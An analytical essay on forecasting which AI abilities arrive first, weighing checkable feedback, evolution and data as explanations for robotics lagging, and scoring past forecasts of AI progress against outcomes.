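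Mathematics has a further advantage if Levine is right that models pick up human reasoning from text, because feedback then only has to make the successful steps more common. People seldom write down how they follow a rope through a tangle, because they do it by looking. A model has to find its own procedure for this, which is harder if it reasons in words, because words describe the shape of a rope poorly.

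Finally, which tasks count as checkable is less clear than it seems. No simple program can mark an explanation of why a man stopped running after a bus. Guo and colleagues used a language model to mark such answers against criteria that people had written for each question. Three models from different companies agreed on more than 95% of the verdicts. A developer could use such marking as a reward in training. But if a language model's verdict counts as a check, almost any task is checkable, and the law is no longer much help in predicting which abilities will come first.

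## Is robotics late because of evolution or because of data?

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, the same year GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few typed examples. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited limited robot data as a reason (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). Robots still fail at most household tasks, and a shortage of data is one explanation.

An older explanation is that evolution improved how animals see and move over hundreds of millions of years, which makes those skills the hardest for engineers to copy. If so, a robot should need far more practice than a person to learn the same job. If the cause is instead a lack of data, robots should improve quickly once somebody records enough movement.

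### Old skills and new ones

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers about as well as an adult, but engineers struggled or failed to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec thought seeing and walking only feel easy because a billion years of evolution have made people good at them, while abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, feels hard because people are still bad at it.

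Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, asked how evolution could have passed such skills on. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, not the 400 that Erdil gives. That is more than 100,000 times too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that people learn the rest during their lives.

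He then estimates how much computing that learning takes. At 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, a brain does 10^23 to 10^25 operations in the billion seconds before a person turns 30. Training GPT-3 already took a number of operations in that range, and the largest models now use far more. They also train on much more data than a person ever encounters. Erdil argues that they would already be superhuman if they learned as efficiently as the brain does. The brain must therefore have better learning methods, at least for some skills.

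Erdil expects evolution to have given humans the largest advantage over AI in skills that are old and vital to survival, because natural selection is slow and improves only what affects survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old too, but being good at it brought little benefit while everyone else was bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for natural selection to have improved it much.

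Forecasters can estimate how much natural selection has shaped a skill by measuring how much it varies between people. Selection tends to bring everyone close to the same high level, so a skill that varies little has probably been through a lot of it. People don't differ tenfold in metabolic efficiency, as mathematicians easily can in productivity. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the typical person with the same amount of training.

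Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether movement varies so little. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts, whom hardly anyone could match however much they trained. Another replied that walking and running are old skills but gymnastics isn't. An ordinary person can walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times the record, but couldn't beat the best chess players with 4.5 times as long to think. The answer depends on which movements count as old, so the signal is easy to adjust after the fact.

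### Is the paradox only a choice of examples?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Choosing the sample is difficult. Researchers like problems that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because they know a solution exists. They also like tasks that machines do much better than people, such as searching the web, because the results are useful.

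Researchers pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. Judging the brightness of a picture is easy for both, so it gets little attention. Predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so there is little progress to discuss. If researchers ignore these two groups, the remaining tasks will seem to confirm Moravec's paradox even if tasks in general don't follow that pattern.

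Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of machine reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that used logical rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs failed in messier settings, where reasoning requires common sense. Reasoning may be a recent skill, but it may also be inseparable from the older abilities it builds on.

Narayanan's argument about selection works well against the slogan that hard things are easy and easy things are hard. It is weaker against Erdil, who compares ordinary jobs such as plumbing and programming and rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. Narayanan also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which looks wrong in mathematics now that Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But he suggested that a lack of checkable feedback may limit AI in fields such as law, and that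 fits the progress in mathematics without any appeal to evolution.

Vision is harder to square with Moravec and Erdil's evolutionary explanation. Sight is far older than language, yet neural networks transformed photo recognition in 2012 and translation only in 2016. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox and stopped after the 2012 breakthrough. The data explanation fits that breakthrough better, since researchers had a large labelled collection of photographs. The evolutionary explanation fits later results better, because models still lose track of a rope that almost anyone can follow, even though the web has billions of pictures.

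### Erdil's list two years later

Erdil also listed the work he expected AI to partly or fully automate first. He gave no dates or tests, so any score of his predictions is approximate.

| Work | Erdil's forecast | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and research | Early | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and got 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Right |
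| Software engineering | Early | Models outgrew METR's original software tasks | Right |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Models make pictures to order, as they already did in 2021 | Partly right, but an easy call |
| Parts of senior management | Early, mainly as help for managers | Erdil set no measure of success | Unscored |
| Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Late | Robots still have trouble loading a dishwasher | Right so far |

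AI has contributed to research as well as passing exams. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By contrast, METR measured a slow rate of improvement in driver assistance, which suggests that perception and movement do take longer.

So Erdil got the order right wherever there is enough evidence to check it. But he could have made the same list without considering evolution, by asking which workers leave digital records. Programmers publish their code and mathematicians publish their proofs, whereas a plumber's hand movements usually go unrecorded. Erdil's own rule also includes data, since he expects early automation where natural selection has done little and where AI can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. His success therefore doesn't show whether evolution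 or data explains the order.

### How to record a movement

To learn a task by imitation, a robot needs examples that pair camera images with the movement that should come next. The web has plenty of video, but ordinary video doesn't include a robot's joint angles.

Potter describes teleoperation, the traditional way to get such examples. A person uses controls linked to a robot to steer its arms through a task, such as pouring water from a pitcher into a glass, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model is then trained to predict the operator's next movement from the images and positions at one moment. Roboticists call this method behavioural cloning. It resembles training a language model to predict the next word.

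Teleoperation produces recordings that match the robot's abilities exactly, but each hour of recording takes an hour of an operator's time and the use of a robot. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they are clumsy at delicate work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

A cheaper method is to record demonstrations without a robot. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes the Universal Manipulation Interface, a copy of a robot's gripper that a person holds and uses like tongs. People can record much faster with it, and because it has the same shape as the robot's gripper, the robot can in principle repeat what they do. The model still has to learn to control the arm behind the gripper, which later requires some data from a real robot.

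### More hours, smaller errors

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The startup was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, about what 250 people could record working 40 hours each. Collecting the data was slower than processing it, since the startup's computers could process almost seven years of recordings a day, or the whole collection in less than five days.

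Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of this data, gave each some extra training on a particular job, and measured how well it predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error on the job, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each job. Generalist's text gives no value for α, so this example uses 0.2, near the middle of the range that Hestness and colleagues found for tasks such as translation and speech recognition. Doubling D then multiplies the error by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, a 13% reduction. Halving the error takes five doublings, or 32 times the data. Across the full range of exponents that Hestness and colleagues found, one doubling would reduce the error by 5% to 22%.

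Robots' prediction errors fall with more data according to the same kind of formula as errors in other fields, which supports the data explanation. The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts that error will keep falling toward zero, and a lower prediction error doesn't show how often a robot will drop a plate. But Generalist also found that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots.

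The company argues that the quality and variety of the recordings matter more than their volume. But when it compared eight collections from different suppliers and methods, the prediction errors it published were within 5% of one another on each group of tasks.

Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to benefit from more training. Generalist says that researchers had seen language models stall in this way only at around 10 million weights. It says the difference "echoes Moravec's Paradox", since movement seems to need more computation than abstract thought. The comparison is suggestive, but it draws on different experiments. A robot model also has to interpret video, so it may need part of the extra size for vision rather than movement.

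### From 64% to 99%, and from minutes to seconds

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, after its collection of recordings had grown to more than 500,000 hours. People made the recordings with low-cost devices they wore while working, and none came from robots. The model then trained on about an hour of robot data for each new task. The company published success rates for three tasks, along with results for GEN-0 and for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

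| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence about data, because the two models differed only in whether they had been pretrained. GEN-1 had about twice as much data as GEN-0, but it also had better training methods, practice through reinforcement learning and human guidance. In the worked example above, doubling the data reduces prediction error by only 13%, so data alone probably didn't take failures from 36% to 1%.

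GEN-1 also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and assembled boxes in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. These results are good, but Generalist selected the tasks and says that others it tried did not reach 99%. Even 99% may not be enough for a factory, because a robot that folds 500 boxes a day would still spoil about five.

The next model needed far less instruction. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported in-context learning for physical tasks. The model has a 30-second memory of its sensor readings and hand movements. Engineers put a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, and the robot then attempted the task. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. When Generalist instead trained the model for ten steps on five minutes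 of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. Those ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so the model must already have learned most of what the tasks required.

The model could also improvise with other tools. After five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana to do the same. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. However, all ten tasks were simple, and skills learned from a single demonstration were more brittle than those learned through further training.

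Paxton describes similar results from two more startups, Skild and Rhoda, and from a robotics team at the Chinese company Ant Group. Skild found that its robots' success at learning from a demonstration rose steadily with scale. Generalist says GEN-1.5 learned to copy demonstrations without any training designed for it, as GPT-3 did with text. Paxton disagrees, saying that this usually doesn't happen by itself in robotics and that developers often have to train for it. If he is right, more recordings alone won't repeat what happened with language.

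Better methods can also replace some of the data. Edward Johns and his team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day, with one demonstration of each, partly by splitting the tasks into smaller pieces. A shortage of recordings alone can't explain why nobody did that earlier.

### Language models at the controls

Google researchers showed in 2023 that a robot could use knowledge from the web. As Williams explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), they took a language model that could read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result was RT-2, a vision-language-action model that took in a camera image and an instruction and produced numbers for the position and rotation of a gripper. The largest version could give only one to three commands a second.

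GPT-6 Astra, a general model, can control a robot arm without that extra stage. It briefly ranked first on a robotics benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, a technical report from October 2026, lists five other reports on Astra as a robot controller. One of them found that Astra understood tasks well but struggled with precise control.

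Astra's results can vary widely between tasks. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece only twice. It was also slow, taking 18.56 seconds per decision, and one session of putting pens in a holder took four hours and cost $55. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, reports that 30 seconds of simulated movement by a humanoid robot required 250 calls to the model. At about 40 seconds per call, that took nearly three hours, and the simulation had to pause during each call.

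Progress since then has been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, making 30 attempts at each. Astra's average success rate was 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's, two months later, was 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, where a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. For two years, the leading model's odds of beating a 2024 robot model doubled about every five months. From September 2026 they doubled every five weeks, mostly because of general models, while specialised robot models stayed on the slower trend. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve for a year, then rose sharply within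 three months.

It isn't clear where the general models got this ability. 数智前线 reports that Astra had no training specific to robots, but the roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, says that its pretraining included first-person video of people and recordings from teleoperation. Playground suggests that laboratories are now training their newest models for robots, based on indirect evidence. Language models that are good at coding are usually good at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the level its coding scores predict, or about nine times the predicted odds. These results can't confirm Playground's explanation, and they provide little evidence about the original Astra.

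Neither account gives the evolutionary explanation much support. If Vedder is right, recordings of movement were the deciding factor, while 数智前线's account implies that a model can learn part of a very old skill from text and pictures. OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, and Shao reports that in November 2026 it moved those researchers into its main research group because its general models had turned out to work on robots.

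### An earlier stage

Generalist compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, but The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* compares robots with GPT-3's weaker predecessor, since they still struggle with jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Vedder also puts robotics at an early stage. Language models first learned from whatever text the web had, then from carefully chosen examples, and since 2024 increasingly from reinforcement learning. He places robotics somewhere between the first two stages. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" because roboticists already know from language models what to do with data they don't yet have.

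Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how far language models are from controlling robots reliably. The models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. They had five practice attempts at each task, from which they could keep only the notes and code they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 scored attempts. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

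A robot's training seems to matter more than the evolutionary age of the skill. Moravec's idea that older skills are harder for machines fits a robot that can do sums but not laundry. But walking is much older than laundry, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Handling clothes is not beyond machines in principle either, since GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row after training on people's movements.

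### One lifetime of practice

The age of a skill may still affect how much practice a machine needs. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are about as many as a person lives through in 31 years, including sleep. Most 31-year-olds can fold a box, while GEN-0 succeeded 81% of the time after extra training on that task. People learn much more from the same number of hours, as Erdil's argument predicts. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they can try things and feel what happens, whereas GEN-0's pretraining consisted of other people's recordings.

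Language models have the same handicap and overcame it with more data. A person listening to nonstop speech for 30 years, at 150 words a minute, would hear about 2.4 billion words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much. Generalist's robots have had the equivalent of one or two such 30-year stretches of experience.

The results therefore favour a lack of data over evolution as the reason robots came late. Evolution is still a plausible reason why robots need so much data, and it may explain why precise handling is still so difficult. On either explanation, manual work could change quickly. Erdil puts plumbers near the end of his list, but he accepts that enough data can make up for worse learning methods, and Narayanan warns that treating robotics as a hard problem gives "false comfort". GPT-3 had a hundred lifetimes of words, and nobody knows whether robots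 need a hundred lifetimes of recordings. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would take about 50 years to collect that much, or less than six if it doubled its rate every year.

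## Would these explanations have predicted the later shifts?

The four explanations all fit the past with a little adjustment, but a backtest is harder to pass.

### Four dates

The table shows the results of this test for forecasts made at the end of each of four years. "Direction" means that a forecaster relying on that factor would have picked the right field. "Date" means that the forecaster would also have predicted the timing to within about two years.

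| Known by the end of | What followed | Architecture | Data | Compute | Benchmark trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Human parity on ImageNet (2015) | Direction | Direction | Direction | Direction and date |
| 2016 | Pretrained transformers pass people on language tests (2018–19) | Neither | Direction | Direction, for the wrong reason | Neither |
| 2019 | GPT-3 learns tasks from a few examples (2020) | Direction | Direction | Direction, and the date of the model | Neither |
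| 2023 | Mathematics and code pull far ahead of vision (2024–26) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Direction |

At the end of 2012, everything pointed to more progress on photographs, but only the benchmark scores could be used to estimate when networks would match people. The best ImageNet error had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, or 5.9 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached the human score of 5.1% in the autumn of 2014. If it had instead kept falling by about 24% a year, it would have reached that score in early 2017. Microsoft's network reached it in February 2015. Both estimates rely on hindsight, because nobody measured the human score until 2014.

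At the end of 2016, the transformer did not exist. A forecaster who relied on architecture would have expected vision to stay ahead, since convolutional networks had matched people and recurrent networks were hard to train on long texts. The supply of text favoured language, but it had done so since 2005, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict when language would advance. Compute also favoured language, because Google's translation system had used 15 times as much compute as the largest vision model. But BERT later succeeded with about 4% of the translation system's compute.

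GPT-3's training compute was easier to predict than its abilities. Training the largest language model of 2019, Google's T5, took 3.3 × 10^22 operations, and GPT-3 took 9.4 times as many, or 3.2 doublings. OpenAI had already published its estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would have appeared in September 2020, four months after GPT-3 did. Epoch AI's later estimate of six months per doubling gives a date of mid-2021. Neither calculation shows that the model would learn new tasks from examples. The language benchmarks of 2019 didn't show this either, because they tested models that engineers had trained for each task.

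By the end of 2023, labs were using transformers for text, pictures and speech, and had billions of pictures to train on. Nothing in architecture, data or compute suggested that models would soon do research mathematics but still miscount mugs. Looking for fields with checkable feedback would have identified the right ones, but Wei and Karpathy stated that rule in 2025, after much of the progress it explains. A column for it in the table would wrongly credit it with predicting results it was based on.

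The explanations would have predicted the direction of change in 10 of the 16 cases but the date in only two, and one of those dates was for a model's size rather than a skill. Even this score is generous, because the table includes only changes that happened and leaves out any that a forecaster would have predicted but that never came. Forecasts that people wrote down at the time can be used to count those misses.

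### Laundry before essays

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would manage 32 specific tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They received 352 replies, and at least 24 respondents considered each task. The dates below are those by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of managing the task.

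| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | Not shown by December 2026 | At least five years too early |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | Early 2024 | Roughly reached by Whisper in 2022 | One to two years too late |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached after February 2023 | Up to three years too late |
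| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | About 2060 | Partly reached by November 2026 | About 33 years too late, if that counts |

The researchers expected AI to manage laundry first and mathematics last, decades after the other three tasks. AI has now at least partly managed every task except laundry. Generalist's robot can fold T-shirts, but the company did not compare its speed with a shop worker's. AI has only partly met the mathematics entry because the survey also required it to think up the theorems, and the Riemann hypothesis was already a famous problem.

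Levermore (2023) scored the whole survey in February 2023, and two of the dates in the table come from his verdicts. He judged that AI had achieved speech transcription but not the essay. The essay verdict seems strict, given that GPT-3 was already writing convincing news articles in 2020. He counted 10 of the 32 tasks as done, while the researchers had expected about nine by then.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers did know something about which tasks were easier. But text and programming advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

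The wording of the survey questions shifted the forecasts by as much as some of these errors. When asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing a task, respondents gave a median of 10 years for transcription. Combining these answers with answers to a question about the probability by a given year lowered the transcription forecast to 7.8 years but raised the essay forecast from 7 years to about 10.

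A good overall score also hid the largest mistakes, because in 2023 nobody could yet tell whether a forecast of 2060 was wrong. Erdil's 2024 list correctly put mathematics early and manual work late, but he had seen eight more years of progress.

### How much data would each field need?

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) at the Chinese company Baidu tried to forecast the resources that each field needed instead of the date. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, they chose a target error for each task, close to the best that experts thought possible, and used the power laws from the group's 2017 experiments to work out how much data would reach it:

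extra data = (current error / target error)^(1/b)

Here b is the size of the exponent. For pictures, b was 0.309 and the error had to fall from 19.4% to 5%, a factor of 3.88. That would require 3.88^3.24, or about 81, times more data. For predicting words, the loss had to fall only from 3.37 to 2.48 nats, but b was 0.066, so that would require about 100 times more data. When b is small, these projections are sensitive to small changes in it. If b had been 0.076, the factor for words would have been 57.

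| Task | Data needed | Weights needed | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion | 85 years |
| Translation | 97 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 14 billion characters | 727 million | 93 days |
| Naming pictures | 103 million pictures | 732 million | 84 days |

Hestness and colleagues concluded that the image and speech targets might not be far off, but that the language targets would require major innovations in spreading training across many chips.

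The language model that had seemed so difficult in the paper was soon too small to be impressive. The paper's figures imply about 3.4 × 10^22 operations for one pass through the 77 billion words. Eight months later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had seven times as many weights as the projected model and used nine times as much compute. That doesn't prove that GPT-3 met the target loss, which applied to a different collection of text. But the obstacle in the projection was compute, and a laboratory willing to pay for it could remove that obstacle within a year. The paper also assumed that language models would remain recurrent networks and urged chip designers to support them, but GPT-3 was a transformer.

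The picture target was supposed to be the easiest to reach but turned out to be the hardest. Google had already trained a network on 300 million pictures in 2017, almost three times the projected number, and its first guess was wrong 20.8% of the time. By 2023, the best network in Smith and colleagues' comparison had trained on about 3 billion pictures and still had an error of 9.6%, so the data estimate was too low by a factor of at least 29. The target may be unreachable, because ImageNet gives only one label to photographs that show several things, and a power law with no minimum error doesn't account for that.

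The projection for speech was much better. Whisper trained on about 6 billion words, or roughly 33 billion characters, which is less than three times the projected 14 billion. Its developers tested it on different recordings, so its error rate can't be compared with the target.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) projected that reaching the 5% target on ImageNet would take 10^28 operations, even on the more favourable of its two curves. The 2019 projection implies about 9 × 10^19 operations for each pass through the images. Even if training took a hundred passes, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about a million. The later paper was right that networks would not reach 5% on the trends of the time. But the two extrapolations were made less than a year apart and disagreed so widely that neither was a reliable guide to the computation required.

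### One year ahead on four tests

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast the best scores on four AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question and had to assign probabilities across the full range of possible scores. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of math competition problems that Steinhardt's group had built, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The other two tested vision. In Something Something v2, models identify what people are doing in short video clips, and in adversarial CIFAR-10, they classify small pictures altered to fool them. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the scores at the end of June 2022.

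| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | About 11 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low, but within the plausible range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high, but within the plausible range |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and Steinhardt himself thought the forecasters were too optimistic in expecting more than 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early. Google announced it on the day the forecasts closed, and if the announcement had come a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked too high instead of far too low. This is a weakness of scoring forecasts at a fixed date, although the 2025 forecast would have been wrong either way.

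Robustness to altered pictures was the only one of the four on which the forecasters expected too much.

Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluates predictions that Steinhardt recorded in July 2022, along with his reasons. The June 2023 MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark. One would expect such results from a forecaster with a sound idea of both the trend and the uncertainty, though two questions are very little evidence.

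His reasons were fairly accurate too. He had expected larger models and better step-by-step working to raise the MATH score, and both probably did. But he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He had also not considered that the next model to set the record might get less extra training on mathematics than Minerva. That model got 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

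In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general records at first gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They raised their forecasts substantially after learning of Minerva's result. The 2023 score alone would have proved their original forecasts wrong.

### Agents and computer use

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested forecasting methods on past data before using one. They sorted 38 language models by release date, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones.

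The chosen method first uses a straight-line fit to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, from its release date. It then converts that rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. In the backtest, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 19.7 points when training compute replaced the release date. The release date probably did better because it also reflects improvements in methods and data, which is evidence against compute as a sufficient explanation. The backtest covered few leading models, so the exact errors are unreliable.

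Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high.

That forecast was for models with carefully designed tools and instructions. For models in a simple set-up, the forecast was only 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% in the simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one. Anyone forecasting an agent's score therefore also has to forecast how hard people will work on its tools, which in this case made a difference three times as large as the typical error in the backtest.

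Computer use tests a different kind of forecast. METR's mid-2025 growth rates implied that computer use would keep improving quickly but stay about two years behind software tasks.

Growth on OSWorld continued at about the rate the 2025 trend implied. The best success rate rose from 12% when the test appeared in 2024 to 66.3% by early 2026, which multiplied the odds of success by about 14. At METR's assumed slope, that means the horizon doubled 4.4 times, or about once every five months.

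Matching people on OSWorld doesn't show that the gap closed, because a model can do that and still fail at computer tasks that take an hour. The forecast of a two-year delay can't be fully checked before mid-2027, when computer use should reach the time horizons that software had in 2025.

### Why a smooth curve can miss a skill

Scaling laws predicted the loss of larger language models well, but nobody could use them to predict GPT-3's abilities. Part of the reason is all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look like a jump. Even with a perfect scoring rule, specific abilities would be hard to predict from the loss, because it is an average over all kinds of text.

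If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.000022 nats. No scaling-law fit is precise enough to detect that change, so a model could learn arithmetic, or fail to, without its loss visibly departing from the fitted curve.

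A forecaster can track the skill's own score instead, but this is unreliable while the score is near zero. If the best model answers two of 100 questions correctly one year and three the next, an S-shaped curve through those points reaches 50% about eight years after the second test. One more correct answer in the second year, which could be luck, would shorten that to between four and five years. The best MATH score was in this low range when Steinhardt's contest began.

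Some failures also have nothing to do with scale. Hestness and colleagues warned in 2017 that a badly configured network can do no better than guessing even when it has enough data to learn. Someone who saw only that network would conclude that the task was out of reach, but the score would rise sharply once an engineer fixed the settings.

### Extending trends or reasoning from causes

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that such leaps are the main reason not to rely on trends. He accepts that extrapolation works for tasks that AI already does tolerably. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends reasoning from causes, such as how much data exists and how hard feedback is to get.

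His best evidence is a series of confident extrapolations that failed. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on programmers who could write rules for every contingency, just before neural networks made this unnecessary. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which omitted reading comprehension, programming and mathematics. Later in the decade, a popular book described AI as a machine for making predictions cheaply, before models began to write and draw.

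These cases support the claim that extrapolators overlook new abilities. They are weaker evidence that causal reasoning does better, because Erdil chose them knowing how they ended, and his main example of a causal forecast has not yet been tested. In that example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in 1999 and used that estimate to predict human-level AI for 2029.

Erdil's own causal estimate gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that researchers will find learning methods as good as the brain's by 2030, but its range is too wide to predict a date. He assumes that finding them could take any total amount of computing between what researchers have already used, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and an upper limit for evolution of 10^45. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely. If researchers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will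 have covered three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of about 20%. He then halves it because the model may be wrong, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because engineers have options that evolution lacked.

Epoch AI has also produced one of the best tools for extrapolation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale:

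score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as ability grows. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, the scale can be used to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even after the older tests have become too easy.

The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score on this scale, C, predicts its METR time horizon, with horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. At the usual rate, the best model would reach about 2.93 six months later, which corresponds to a horizon of a little over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The trend was about right, although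 the 12-hour estimate is too uncertain to be a strict test.

The scale can't predict which field will advance, because it describes each model with a single number. The exceptions follow the division between language and vision. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their ability score implied on a programming test and worse on one that uses pictures. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A forecaster who used only the ability score would have missed both differences.

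Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, combine a trend with a cause. They suggest that steady exponential growth is really a series of breakthroughs, each of which rises quickly and then levels off. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two such curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning that developers add through further training:

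h = g₁ · b · (1 + g₂ · r)

Here b and r are S-shaped curves over time, and g₁ and g₂ are fitted constants. The basic curve passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, growth would then flatten. This projection stays close to METR's until July 2026 and falls below it afterwards.

They also fitted one S-shaped curve directly to the horizons, with its steepest point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at its steepest point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were at most about 200 minutes, so the ceiling would be under seven hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above that. The forecast was wrong even though the curve had fitted the earlier data, from 15 models, far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

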